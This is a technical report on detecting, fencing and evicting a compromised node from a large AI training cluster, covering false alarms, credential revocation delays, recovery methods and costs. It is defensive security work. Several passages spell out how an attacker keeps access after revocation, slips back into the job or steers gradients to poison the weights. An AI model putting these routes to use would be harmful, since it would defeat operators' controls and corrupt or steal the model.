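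| Response to a failed check | Healthy nodes removed in the reference run | Added delay when the alarm is real | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic eviction | About 14 | None | One update can remove every node |
| Second check with different evidence | Almost none, if the errors are independent | About a minute | Misses attacks that only one method can see |
| Human confirmation | Few | Half an hour, or longer at night | Needs staff at all hours |

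It seems best for the operator's system to remove a node automatically if it fails both kinds of check, and for a person to decide if the checks disagree. The system should also stop removing nodes and call a person when three or more fail in the same hour. Independent errors would cause that in only about one run in 1,000, so the failures almost certainly have a common cause, such as an update or an attacker spreading through the cluster.

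If a person overrules a Keylime alarm, somebody also has to restart the checks on that node, or it will run unwatched for the rest of the job.

Published tests are too small to show what false alarm rate an operator should expect. AEGIS raised no alerts in 42 legitimate actions, but a system with a true false alarm rate of 7 percent would have about a one-in-20 chance of doing that well. It would take about 300,000 checks without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. Hourly checks of the 2,000 nodes would reach that number in just over six days, so the operator could run the monitor for a week before the job starts, recording alarms without acting on them.

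## How a revocation takes effect

A node that triggers an alarm keeps its access until some part of the system stops accepting it. The operator can have the issuer refuse it new credentials, but its current ones work until they expire. To end access sooner, the operator has to make every service that accepts those credentials, including storage, reject them before they expire. Neither approach works against a stolen shared key like MUNGE's, which the operator has to replace on every host.

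### Refusing renewal

On a cluster that uses SPIRE, an administrator bans the node's agent on the SPIRE server. The server then refuses the agent's signing requests and any new attempt to prove the node's identity. SPIRE can also evict an agent without banning it, but a compromised node could then rejoin because it still has the hardware or cloud document that identifies it.

After the issuer refuses to renew a node's certificates, the ones it already has keep working until they expire. With SPIRE's defaults, that takes 30 to 60 minutes. Any extra validity that protects the job from an issuer outage also extends a refused node's access by the same amount. With 36-hour certificates renewed after 12 hours, a refused node keeps its access for at least a day.

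An attacker who controls the node also controls the agent, and can renew the certificate every few minutes instead of waiting for the halfway point of its lifetime. After a revocation, the attacker can therefore usually keep access for a full certificate lifetime, so the operator should plan for 60 minutes with one-hour certificates.

Refusing one node has few side effects, since the other 1,999 renew as usual.

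### Rejecting credentials that are still valid

Issuers traditionally revoke a certificate by adding its serial number to a signed revocation list and publishing the list. Each service downloads the list on a schedule and rejects the certificate at the next handshake. The delay is the time until the next list is published plus the time until the service downloads it. If both happen hourly, the delay can reach two hours, by which time a one-hour certificate has expired anyway. Lists are therefore useful mainly for credentials that last days or longer. The operator must decide what a service does when it can't download a current list. If the service accepts certificates without one, an attacker can keep access by blocking the download. If it rejects all certificates, an outage at the issuer stops the job from saving checkpoints.

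The resource can instead ask the issuer about each credential it receives. In Kubernetes, a service sends the token to the cluster's API server through the TokenReview interface. The API server checks the token's signature and expiry time and whether the pod and service account still exist. The answer is current, but the service can't accept anyone while the API server is down. Caching the answers for a minute reduces the load to about 33 requests a second for 2,000 nodes and delays a revocation by up to a minute. With this cache, the job survives an issuer outage of only about a minute, compared with 30 minutes for a SPIFFE certificate that services check on their own.

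The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, has developed a way to push revocations to resources. Its Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends signed security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as the end of a session or a change in a device's compliance. A service registers to receive events about the identities it deals with. When something changes, the service receives an event, verifies its signature and can then close the session. Hamlin (2025), in *Exceed NIST 1800-35’s Zero Trust demonstrations with continuous, context-aware identity*, contrasts this with products that check a device's status every five, ten or fifteen minutes. Hamlin works for SGNL, which sells a CAEP product, and gives no measured delays. CAEP should reduce the delay to seconds if every service supports it. In a training cluster, the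 operator would probably have to write the receiving software for the storage gateway and the scheduler.

A cloud provider can reject credentials by their age. When an administrator revokes a role's active sessions on AWS, this attaches a rule to the role that denies every action to sessions opened before a cut-off time, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. The cut-off is set about 30 seconds in the future to include sessions opened while the rule is still spreading across AWS. After the cut-off, anyone with permission to use the role can open a new session and continue.

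AWS's documentation is inconsistent on whether this counts as revocation. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that issued credentials cannot be revoked, while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* tells administrators that they can revoke them. Both describe the same mechanism, in which the credential stays valid until it expires, but AWS evaluates the role's permissions at every request, so the credential no longer permits anything after the change.

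The age rule works well against a thief with a copied token who can't get another, but it does nothing against a compromised node, which opens a new session half a minute later like the healthy ones. The rule can also disrupt healthy nodes. AWS notes that its command-line tool keeps using a cached credential after a revocation until the credential expires or the user deletes the cache. If a job's client library does the same and renews a one-hour session 15 minutes before it expires, some nodes would use a rejected credential for up to 45 minutes. At least one checkpoint would come due in that time and fail.

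Kubernetes has no command for invalidating a pod's token, so the operator deletes the pod instead. Kubernetes starts rejecting the token 60 seconds after the pod's deletion timestamp, which is normally the time of the request plus a grace period for the pod to shut down. With the usual 30-second grace period, the total delay is 90 seconds. Some operators give training pods ten minutes to save their work, which raises the total to 11 minutes. On a healthy node, the token usually stops working sooner, because Kubernetes removes the pod's record as soon as the node confirms that the pod has stopped. A compromised node may not send that confirmation, but the operator can force the deletion, which removes the record without waiting for the node.

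Kubernetes may start a replacement for the deleted pod, and the compromised node is a likely place for it because it now has eight free accelerators. The operator therefore has to close the node to new pods before deleting the old one. Many services outside the cluster also verify tokens themselves instead of checking with the API server. The Kubernetes documentation warns that such a service will accept a token until it expires, even if its pod is gone. Cloud token services usually work this way, so a thief could still exchange a deleted pod's token for a new cloud session.

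Kubernetes can bind a token to a Secret, a small stored record, instead of to a pod. An operator can then revoke the token by deleting the Secret, without stopping the rank. The job has to request such tokens itself, because the ones Kubernetes supplies automatically are bound to the pod.

| Method | Delay after the operator acts | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse renewal in SPIRE | Up to 60 minutes with one-hour certificates | None for other nodes |
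| Revocation list | Time to the next list plus time to the next download | An outage may block everyone or let everyone in |
| Ask the issuer at each request | As long as services cache the answer | No access while the issuer is down |
| Push an event | Seconds in principle | Every service needs software to receive events |
| Deny older AWS sessions | A few minutes | All nodes with that role need new sessions |
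| Delete a Kubernetes pod | Up to 90 seconds with the usual grace period; until expiry at services that verify tokens on their own | The pod's ranks stop |

### Documented and measured delays

Large cloud providers store copies of their access rules on many servers, and a change takes time to reach them all. AWS says only that permission changes may take a few minutes. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, updated in August 2026, states that an access policy change typically takes two minutes but may take seven minutes or longer. A change to group membership typically takes several minutes but may take hours, and removing a member is generally slower than adding one. An operator can therefore usually block one identity faster by writing a rule that names it than by removing it from a group.

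A deleted credential can keep working for much longer than users expect. Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, reports ten trials by the security company Aikido. In each trial, the testers created a Google API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. Google tells users in its console that a deleted key can no longer make requests. It closed Aikido's report without a fix and, as Leon understands it, regards the delay as a known property of the system.

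One minute after the key was deleted, 79 percent of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another. Even at 5 percent, an attacker sending four requests a second would succeed once every five seconds on average. The key therefore remains usable until the last server stops accepting it.

A training job rarely uses API keys of this kind. Leon found that the keys of Google service accounts, which programs are more likely to use, stopped working after about five seconds. But deleting such a key doesn't cancel the access tokens already made with it, which typically last an hour. Google's delays thus ranged from about five seconds to 23 minutes depending on the type of credential, so an operator can't infer the delay for one type from another. It would be sensible to test the exact type the job uses by revoking a spare credential and trying it until it fails.

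Even a delay of seconds can matter if the attacker can use the old credential to get a new one. Leon cites Eduard Agavriloae's finding that deleted AWS access keys could still create new credentials for about four seconds. AWS's age rule sets its cut-off 30 seconds ahead to allow for such delays, but AWS says policy changes can take a few minutes to take effect. If the rule takes three minutes to reach every server and the stolen session has permission to assume the role again, a thief could open a new session in the second minute, after the cut-off, and the rule would never apply to it. AWS lets administrators repeat the revocation with a later cut-off, and a repeat after ten minutes would close most of this gap.

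Sometimes the system that distributes access changes breaks while existing access rules keep working. IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023) reproduces a December 2023 status notice in which AWS reported longer delays for new and changed roles, users and policies. Requests that relied on existing rules were unaffected. During that outage, a new rule blocking a stolen credential would have arrived late, and the credential would have kept working until then.

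### One node or the whole run

Most training jobs give all their nodes the same role or service account, so the easiest revocation applies to all 2,000 nodes. If the operator of the reference run denies the shared role, training continues until the next checkpoint and then every write fails, as it would if the credential had expired.

To deny one node, the operator has to give each node its own name, prevent the node from choosing that name, and make the resources check it. On AWS, 2,000 nodes can share one role, because each node can have its own session and a rule can deny a single session by name. The session name can change if the session assumes a second role, so AWS also offers a label called the source identity, which carries over to later roles and which nobody can change once it is set.

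Both labels come from the request that opens the session. If a compromised node makes that request itself, it may be able to use a healthy node's name for its next session. On AWS's own virtual machines, AWS prevents this for the role attached to the machine by using the instance ID as the session name. Elsewhere, a service outside the node should request the sessions and fill in the labels.

The operator also has to check where the permission comes from, because a storage bucket's own policy can grant access directly. In that case, removing the permission from the role isn't enough, and the operator has to add an explicit denial.

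In SPIRE, an operator can easily refuse one node at the issuer, but the storage service may not be able to tell the nodes apart. If one registration entry identifies every training process as the trainer, all 2,000 nodes present the same identity, and deleting the entry would cut them all off. Banning one node's agent affects only that node, but its last certificate carries the same identity as the others. If the operator writes one entry per node, with the node's name in the identity, the storage service can refuse a single node immediately. A script could create the 2,000 entries at launch.

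Kubernetes puts the node's name in a pod's token, and TokenReview returns that name, so a storage gateway that uses TokenReview can refuse requests from pods on a particular node. The API server doesn't check that the node still exists when it receives the token, so deleting the node's record doesn't by itself invalidate its pods' tokens.

Lustre with a shared key and NCCL's connections don't identify individual nodes, so an operator can't deny access to just one. Even where access can be denied to a single node, that node can't write its part of the next checkpoint, so the job has to replace it or continue without it before that checkpoint.

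### Adding up the exposure window

The exposure window, from the compromise to the end of the attacker's access, is the sum of five times:

window = detection + decision + propagation + remaining credential lifetime + remaining connection lifetime

Detection lasts until an alarm, and decision lasts until a person or system acts on it. Propagation is the time the change takes to reach the issuer or the resources. The last two terms, the remaining lifetimes of the credential and of any connections opened with it, depend on the revocation method. If the operator only refuses renewal, the attacker can use the current credential until it expires and can keep using those connections afterward. If the resource checks a deny rule at every request, both terms are practically zero.

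Suppose a thief copies a one-hour storage token just after a node receives it. If nobody notices, the thief has access for 60 minutes, until the token expires. The operator can shorten that time only by detecting the theft, reviewing the alarm and propagating the revocation within the hour. If a person takes 30 minutes to review the alarm and propagation takes three, detection has to take less than 27 minutes. Revocation therefore helps little when a one-hour token is stolen, but it helps a lot with longer-lived tokens. If the token lasted 12 hours and the alarm came after an hour, the same response would end access after 93 minutes instead of 720.

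The table compares this with a compromised node, which can keep renewing its credentials until somebody detects the attack. It uses the worst case for each term, assuming the attack leaves a trace in the node's files that an hourly check finds.

| Term | Stolen one-hour token, nobody notices | Compromised node, storage with a deny rule | Compromised node, storage, renewal refused | Compromised node, fabric |
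|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Never happens | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Decision by a person | Never happens | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Propagation | Never happens | 3 minutes | Seconds | Seconds |
| Remaining credential lifetime | 60 minutes | None | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Remaining connection lifetime | None | None | 71 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| Total | 1 hour | 1 hour 33 minutes | 3 hours 41 minutes | 15 hours |

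The 71-minute figure applies to a gRPC connection with a maximum age of one hour and a five-minute grace period. The 12.5-hour figure applies when the nodes re-authenticate at every full restart, or at the next checkpoint if 12 hours pass without a full restart.

For storage with a deny rule, detection is the largest part of the delay, and speeding up propagation from three minutes to three seconds would hardly matter. If the operator only refuses renewal, the credential and the connection account for more than half of the total delay. On the fabric, the connection accounts for most of it. If the attacker changes only what is in memory and no check detects the change, none of the methods above makes any difference.

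An hour is also long compared with the time an attacker needs. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a thief with a storage token could copy them in about 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Even a fast revocation would probably come too late to keep the weights secret, so the operator should also limit what each token permits. Between restarts, for instance, a training job needs to write checkpoints but not read them, so it can use a write-only token, which is of little use to someone trying to steal the model.

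### What NIST's demonstrations covered

*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), the NIST practice guide SP 1800-35, describes 19 example systems that NIST built with 24 technology companies. Its findings list periodic re-authentication of the user, the requesting machine and the machine hosting the resource as fundamental to deciding whether a session may continue. They describe repeated checks of the machines' health as only "highly desirable".

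One group of 17 scenarios, called Confidence Level, deals largely with access that should end during a session. In some, the user, the requesting machine or the resource fails to re-authenticate, and the system closes the session. In others, the requesting machine falls out of compliance, or the user tries to open something forbidden. According to the guide, a session in two early systems will "eventually be terminated" if the periodic checks fail, but the guide gives no time limit. Those systems never checked the machine hosting the resource.

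A separate group of five scenarios covers unattended programs, in which one service calls another, including calls between containers. These scenarios are closer to a training job, but they assume that both services are already identified and compliant, and the only outcome is whether the system grants or denies the call. None describes a service that loses access partway through a long connection because its machine has failed a check. Borchert and colleagues also left both groups out of scope for five of the 19 systems, but included them for the 13 built in the last phase.

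Some of the guide's responses would be dangerous in a training cluster. In one scenario, a request comes from a machine the organization already suspects, and the system denies the request and closes every open session that uses the same identity. This is sensible for an employee whose laptop has been hacked, since the attacker may be using the same account elsewhere. But if 2,000 nodes share one service account, the same response to a single suspicious node would cut off the whole job.

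The guide reports that systems often had several policy decision points that didn't exchange information, so one could have a record that a machine was out of compliance while another continued to admit it. In one system, a tool that discovered a problem with a device couldn't report it to the product that managed devices. A training cluster could easily have the same gap. When Keylime fails a node, that result has to reach the SPIRE server, the cloud's access rules, the scheduler and the file system, and the operator has to build and test each of those links before the run starts.

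## Removing a compromised node without ending the run

Refusing a node's credentials doesn't take it out of the training job. In the reference run, a refused node can keep sending gradients over the fabric for up to 13.5 hours, even if the operator re-authenticates the ranks regularly. To stop it sooner, the operator has to remove it from the job while keeping the work of the other 1,999 nodes.

The central step is fencing, which means cutting a node off from outside, by means it cannot refuse. Administrators of database clusters have long fenced servers that stop responding, so that two machines never write to the same disk. For a training job, a safe order is:

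1. Save the evidence that exists outside the node.
2. Fence the node.
3. Deny its identity at the issuer and at every service that accepts it.
4. Abort the collective operation in which the other ranks are waiting.
5. Admit a spare node that has just passed attestation, with new credentials.
6. Rebuild the group of ranks without the old node.
7. Restore the state that the old node held.
8. Resume training, and confirm that services reject the old identity.

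Training continues during step 1 but stalls at step 2, because the other ranks wait for the fenced node. From then until step 8, each second costs about $9.

### Saving evidence and fencing the node

Attestation logs, alarms, switch traffic counts and the issuer's records are already on other machines, so the operator can copy them in about a minute. The operator should also switch off any automatic deletion of old checkpoints.

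It is better to cut a compromised node's network connection before copying its memory, because the attacker would otherwise stay connected during the copy. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training servers with 2 terabytes of main memory each, which would take almost seven minutes to copy at 5 gigabytes a second. Cutting the network first works only if the fence leaves the power on.

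| Way to fence | Memory afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the node's switch ports | Intact | The operator has to find every port |
| Remove the node from the fabric partition | Intact | Covers only the fabric, and only if the switches enforce it |
| Switch off the power | Lost | The attacker may control the management controller |

Training servers at ByteDance have eight links to the fabric, and a server usually has at least one more for storage and administration. An operator who disables only the fabric links leaves the attacker with a path to the checkpoint store.

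Partitions are weaker, because the attacker can influence the compromised node's adapter and the other nodes' adapters still accept the old partition number. So the switches have to drop the compromised node's packets, which the InfiniBand standard allows but doesn't require.

Cutting a node's power removes it from the job on any kind of network. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a server's management controller can power-cycle the server over a separate network, independently of the operating system. They also list known weaknesses of these controllers, including insecure remote interfaces and ways to get from the controller into the host. If the attacker has reached the controller, the operator needs another way to cut power, such as the rack's power unit. The operator should turn the node off rather than power-cycle it, because a rebooted node runs its start-up scripts and may try to rejoin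 the job.

The best sequence is to disable the node's switch ports, copy its memory and then turn off the power. The operator should check the switch's own counters to confirm that the node is cut off. Cloud customers usually can't access the switches, so they may have to stop the machine through the provider's interface, which loses the memory.

### What goes wrong if denial comes first

Suppose the operator of the reference run bans the node's SPIRE agent at 14:00 and plans to fence the node at 14:10. The agent checks in with the server every five seconds, so the attacker learns of the ban almost immediately. The node's certificate may remain valid for up to an hour, and its fabric connections stay open.

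In ten minutes, an attacker can erase logs and copy credentials to another machine. The attacker can also start a program on a healthy node, because PyTorch's distributed features run work sent by other ranks without checking it. By the time the operator fences the compromised node at 14:10, the attacker no longer needs it.

Automatic restarts can let a compromised node rejoin the job. If the operator denies the node access to storage, its next checkpoint write fails. Training code that treats the error as fatal then restarts the job. A warm restart keeps every machine that appears healthy, so the compromised node reconnects with the rest.

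If the operator fences the node first, the attacker gets no warning. The operator still has to deny the node's identity, because the attacker may have copied credentials to other machines and a technician or repair script may later re-enable the port. Denial can take minutes or longer to spread, depending on the credential, but the operator can start it seconds after the fence and move on without waiting.

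### An old membership secret that still works

The ranks reconnect under the same job id as before, which every former member has. If the group has room for 2,000 nodes, the first 2,000 to connect can fill it.

This means that if the operator only reboots the compromised node, or misses one of its ports, that node can take the spare's place. When the 1,999 healthy nodes return to the meeting point, the compromised node already has its software loaded and can arrive before the spare has finished starting up. The spare then waits outside as the 2,001st node, and the job resumes normally with the attacker still in it.

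To prevent this, the operator needs a new job id, a new random secret for each restart, and a key-value store that accepts only nodes on a current list. After the compromised node has been fenced off, a service outside the job should deliver the secret over authenticated connections.

The Slurm key is a bigger problem because the compromised node has a copy. Copying the next MUNGE key to all nodes in advance, as described earlier, doesn't help because the compromised node received that key too. The operator has to generate another key and send it to all the other hosts. With the update tool in the earlier example, that takes ten minutes, about as long as a full restart. With a faster recovery, training can resume before the key change is complete, but the attacker may still use a copy of the old key from another machine until the last host drops it.

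### Why hardware recovery isn't enough

Most tools for removing a node from a training job deal with broken hardware. A broken node crashes, hangs or slows down, and the other ranks detect this because they are waiting for it. A compromised node can keep up with every step without causing a timeout, and the attacker can make it report good health.

Even good diagnostic tools depend on visible failures. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into test jobs, all of which made the job hang, and their tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. When a job stalls, ByteDance's system compares what the program is doing on each machine, treats the majority as healthy, and evicts the whole group of machines around the outliers. Evicting the whole group offers some protection against false reports, because a node that sends one is removed along with its stuck neighbors,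 but it doesn't help if the attacker keeps the job running.

Restarting on the same machines, the usual response to a failure, is also wrong for a break-in. Wan and colleagues found that, across 19 large jobs, such restarts resolved 22.7 percent of failures. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the processes could resolve 73 percent. Recovery software therefore tends to let failed machines rejoin the job. Horovod, a library for distributed training, blocks failed hosts permanently by default, but operators can set a cooldown after which a host may return. In its documentation's example, the cooldown starts at 10 seconds.

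A node can reasonably rejoin the run after a network glitch, but a compromised node shouldn't rejoin during the run. According to Guo and Tomlinson, attacks on the firmware that starts a server can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. The operator therefore needs to put suspected machines in a separate state that repair scripts can't clear.

For SageMaker HyperPod, AWS's managed training clusters, *Manually replace or reboot a node* recommends rebooting first for problems such as hung processes. To replace a Slurm node, an administrator sets its state to "fail" with a reason that requests replacement. According to the page, the node then "waits for the currently running jobs to finish" before a healthy instance takes its place.

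Read literally, this would leave a node flagged at the end of day 3 of the reference run in place for 27 more days. HyperPod also has an automatic resume function that watches for nodes in the "fail" state, but the page doesn't explain whether it would interrupt the job sooner. An operator should test this with a small job. The documented alternative is to force the node's state to "down", which kills all jobs and may lose unsaved work.

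Neither command fences the compromised node, so the operator has to do that separately. The new instance takes the old one's host name, so a rule that blocks the old node by name also blocks its replacement. If the operator then lifts the rule, credentials stolen from the old node may work again. Identities should therefore include something unique to the machine, such as its instance ID. AWS warns that restarting the Slurm controller during a replacement can make the replacement fail. Changing Slurm's key can require such a restart, so the operator has to finish one operation before starting the other.

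### Ways to recover

After the compromised node is fenced off, the healthy ranks still hold almost everything the job needs. Kim and colleagues divide this into model state (the weights and the optimizer's values) and process state (such as memory buffers and connections). A full restart discards both on every node, while faster methods keep as much as possible.

#### Full restart from a checkpoint

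In tests by Wan and colleagues, a cold restart, which puts the whole job back in the queue, took 454 seconds with 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds with 16,384. The larger test is close in size to the reference run.

Published times for each restart step differ widely. Salpekar and colleagues needed 17 seconds to connect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000, using their own version of NCCL. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, reports that connecting the GPUs takes over 10 minutes on large clusters, and that assigning ids to the training processes can take more than 1,000 seconds with only 2,048 GPUs. Operators should therefore measure restarts on their own clusters before relying on these figures.

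Keeping standby machines ready removes most of the wait for replacements. ByteDance keeps a few spares with their software installed and their hardware checked. In two production jobs on 9,600 GPUs, the mean time from locating a fault to a successful restart was 93 seconds for GPU software errors and 109 seconds for operating system crashes. The same system saves a copy of the training state in memory at every step, with less than 1 percent overhead, so a restart can lose far less than 30 minutes of work.

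Those standby checks look for broken hardware. After a security eviction, the operator should attest the spare again when it joins, because an attacker on the same network could have reached it while it waited.

#### Hot spares

A hot spare replaces the compromised node while the other ranks keep their processes running. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) copies each rank's optimizer state to a neighboring node at every step. The weights need no extra copy if the job already keeps several complete copies of the model on different nodes.

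When a node fails, the other ranks pause and a spare takes its place. The ranks rebuild their communication groups, and the spare gets its weights from a healthy node and its optimizer state from its neighbor. Recovery took 17 seconds with 32 GPUs and 30 seconds with 512, compared with 150 seconds for a restart from a checkpoint. The job loses at most the step that the failure interrupted.

Rebuilding the groups takes most of the time, so the method slows down as the cluster grows. After a break-in, the job may not be able to trust the neighbor's copy of the optimizer state, because it came from the compromised node. PHOENIX also coordinates the recovery through a PyTorch key-value store, where a node that still has network access could announce itself as a member. For some faults, the system resets the failed node and readmits it as its own replacement. An operator would have to turn that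 off for suspected break-ins.

#### Restarting within the process

An ordinary restart ends the training program and starts it again, while an in-process restart keeps the program running and restarts only the training loop, which avoids repeating much of the set-up. AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* places this method between restarting from a checkpoint and elastic training.

Leto keeps the model's memory in a separate process and prepares a second training process on the same GPUs. If the first crashes, the second takes over. Kim and colleagues tested Leto on up to 72 GPUs with a failure every 10 minutes, and it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint methods. One such method, tested on 64 GPUs with a prepared spare, took 88 seconds to recover, including 53 seconds repeating lost work.

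Leto is fast because it reuses the machine that failed. An operator can't do that after a break-in, because the attacker controls the memory where Leto keeps its state. In-process restarts are still useful on the 1,999 healthy nodes, which can wait for a spare without reloading their programs.

#### Shrinking the job

Elastic training lets a job continue with fewer nodes. In Horovod, a script lists the available hosts, and the operator sets a minimum and a maximum number of processes. If a worker disappears, the others go back to the last state they saved in memory, form a new group and continue. If too few remain, the job pauses for up to 10 minutes by default while it waits for more.

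The new group copies its starting state from one worker, giving priority to long-standing workers. If the compromised node is among the oldest members and still in the group, its copy of the model may overwrite everyone else's. The operator should therefore fence the node before triggering any membership change. Horovod can also remove a worker without any rollback, but this relies on the worker's cooperation.

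Rebuilding the group can take only tens of milliseconds for hundreds of nodes. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, cites this measurement and treats the time as negligible. Removing a node is still difficult because large models don't fit on one node. A missing node usually leaves a gap in one copy of the model, so the job has to drop that copy and all the nodes that share it.

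Suppose the reference run has 20 groups of 100 nodes, each group holding one copy of the model. Removing one node idles the other 99 in its group and cuts throughput by 5 percent, which costs 1,600 dollars an hour. That comes to about 270 dollars if the group is idle for ten minutes and about 270,000 dollars if it is idle for a week.

#### Fault tolerance at every step

Per-step fault tolerance also drops one group at a time, but decides at each step which groups take part. In PyTorch's *torchft* library, a coordinating service tracks the healthy groups, and the job sums only their gradients. According to PyTorch, the healthy groups continue without a global interruption. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Large-Scale Training*, brought torchft to AMD's GPUs as an alternative to restarting from checkpoints. PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes a test in which a job trained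 through 2,000 artificial failures, about one every 15 seconds, without checkpoints.

Meta ran the largest test of this approach, using its own protocol on 98,000 GPUs in 12 groups. When Salpekar and colleagues killed one group, the job stalled for about three minutes, then for roughly another 100 seconds when the group returned. They traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a software bug and a mechanism that smooths changes in power use, and expect fixes to cut that stall to about a minute and a half. In experiments on 256 GPUs, dropping and restoring groups had no significant effect on the finished model.

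A returning group copies its weights from a healthy one while the others train the next step, and contributes a gradient of zero for that step. One rank in each group reports its next step number, and the groups with the highest number count as healthy. An attacker who controlled one group's reporting rank could claim a far higher number, and all the other groups would then copy their weights from that group. As with Horovod, the compromised node therefore has to be fenced off before recovery begins.

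| Method | Tested on | Time to recover | Work lost | Needs a replacement node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart through the queue (Wan and colleagues) | 2,048 to 16,384 GPUs | 454 to 768 seconds | Since the last checkpoint | Yes |
| Restart with standbys (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 GPUs | 93 seconds on average after a GPU software error | Little, with copies in memory | Yes |
| Hot spare (Xie and colleagues) | 32 to 512 GPUs | 17 to 30 seconds | At most one step | Yes |
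| Reusing the same machine (Kim and colleagues) | Up to 72 GPUs | 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than checkpoint methods | Part of one step | No, but unusable after a break-in |
| Shrinking (*SPARe*) | Hundreds of nodes | Tens of milliseconds to rebuild the group | Depends on the last saved state | No, at reduced speed |
| Per-step fault tolerance (Salpekar and colleagues) | 98,000 GPUs | 3 minutes, plus 100 seconds on return | One step | No, at reduced speed |

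All of these times come from hardware failures or deliberate kills. None includes saving evidence, fencing a node or denying its identity.

### What one eviction costs

In the reference run, removing a node with a full restart loses 15 minutes of work on average, because the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. The restart takes another 10 minutes. At $32,000 an hour, the 25 minutes cost about $13,300.

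Removing a node can easily cost more if the other ranks have to wait for a timeout. In the 2024 forum post *NCCL Timeout when fail one node*, a user killed one of two training processes, and the other waited 10 minutes in a collective operation before timing out. The same wait after fencing a node in the reference run would add 5,300 dollars, so step 4 aborts the operation immediately.

PHOENIX is the fastest published method for replacing a node. Its recovery time rose by about three seconds each time the number of GPUs doubled. If that trend held, recovery would take about 46 seconds with 16,000 accelerators. Losing one 20-second step and taking 30 seconds to confirm the fence would bring the total to 96 seconds, which would cost about 850 dollars. This estimate is optimistic because nobody has published a test at that size.

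Per-step fault tolerance has stronger evidence behind it because Meta tested it on a larger cluster. Two stalls totaling 280 seconds would cost about 2,500 dollars, and running without one group in 20 for ten minutes would add about 270 dollars.

The table applies these costs to the 14 healthy nodes that hourly checks would wrongly fail over 30 days, assuming the operator evicts each one separately.

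| Recovery method | One eviction | 14 false evictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full restart after the 10-minute timeout | 18,700 dollars | 261,000 dollars |
| Full restart, with the operation aborted at once | 13,300 dollars | 187,000 dollars |
| Per-step fault tolerance | 2,800 dollars | 39,000 dollars |
| Hot spare, scaled up from 512 GPUs | 850 dollars | 12,000 dollars |

With slow recovery, the cost of 187,000 dollars is only 0.8 percent of the price of the run. But reviewing all 14 alarms takes about seven hours of staff time, which costs far less, so an operator has good reason to have a person confirm each one. At 850 dollars, it is better to evict first and investigate afterwards, because a half-hour review gives a real attacker another half hour. Three failures in an hour should still call for a person.

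Removing additional nodes in the same interruption adds little delay. ByteDance's engineers accept evicting six or seven healthy machines along with one or two faulty ones, because identifying exactly which are faulty would take longer. After a suspected break-in, an operator can likewise remove machines that the compromised node contacted unexpectedly.

The number of spare machines limits how many nodes can be removed without ending the run. Wan and colleagues keep enough spares to cover the failures on 99 days out of 100. The reference run has 4.6 interruptions a day, so it needs 10 spares by that standard if each interruption uses one. The false evictions raise this to 11. Each extra spare costs about $11,500 for the month.

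If the evidence of compromise is weak, the operator can wait and remove the node at the next hardware failure, which adds almost no downtime. The next failure is 5.2 hours away on average, and if the alarm is real, the attacker keeps access until then. This delay seems acceptable for a node that failed one check and passed a different one, but not for a node that failed both.

### When to stop the whole job

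Removing one node works only if the attacker doesn't control the systems that carry out the removal. An attacker who controls the scheduler can choose the spare, so the sequence fails at step 5. An attacker who controls the issuer can get new credentials, and one who controls the program that manages the fabric can undo the fence. In any of these cases, the operator should stop the run without using the scheduler, for example by disabling switch ports or cutting power. Stopping 16,000 accelerators at once changes the power draw abruptly, so the operator should agree on a procedure with the data center beforehand.

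A shared source of infection also calls for stopping the whole run. All 2,000 nodes normally start from the same container image. If the attacker got in through that image, the spare has the same flaw, so each eviction replaces one compromised machine with another.

The cause is harder to judge when several nodes appear compromised at once. Two machines with the same failure may have received the same bad update. But if switch data shows that one contacted the other before the second alarm, the attacker is probably spreading and may already be on nodes that haven't triggered an alarm. An operator who removes one node at a time might never catch up with the attacker during the run. It is safer to stop the run, attest every machine after a reboot, replace the shared keys and readmit only the machines that pass. This is also safer if the cluster runs out of attested spares and the job can't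 shrink.

A one-day stop in the reference run costs 768,000 dollars if the accelerators sit idle. Continuing wastes the same amount if the operator later has to discard the day's work, so if the probability of that is p, continuing wastes p × 768,000 dollars on average. On these costs alone, continuing is cheaper unless the operator is certain to discard the work. But the operator may be able to use the machines for something else after checking them. If that recovers half the day's cost, stopping costs 384,000 dollars and is cheaper once p exceeds one half. An attacker who still has access can also do other harm, such as stealing the weights. Even if the machines sit idle, stopping is better when the expected cost of that harm exceeds (1 − p) × 768,000 dollars.

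## Deciding which weights and checkpoints to trust afterwards

Fencing stops a compromised node from doing anything more, but its gradients have already gone into every copy of the weights.

Suppose again that the reference run has 20 groups of 100 nodes, each group holding one copy of the model. The update for any part of the model uses the average of 20 gradients, G = (g₁ + … + g₂₀) / 20. An attacker in group 1 who wants that average to equal T can send 20T − (g₂ + … + g₂₀). If the attacker doesn't know the other gradients, sending a value much larger than their sum has nearly the same effect. Training jobs usually cap the size of each update, which limits how far one step can move the weights but doesn't restrict the direction. The attacker's node can also pass false intermediate results to the other 99 nodes in its group, which then compute wrong gradients for their own parts of the model.

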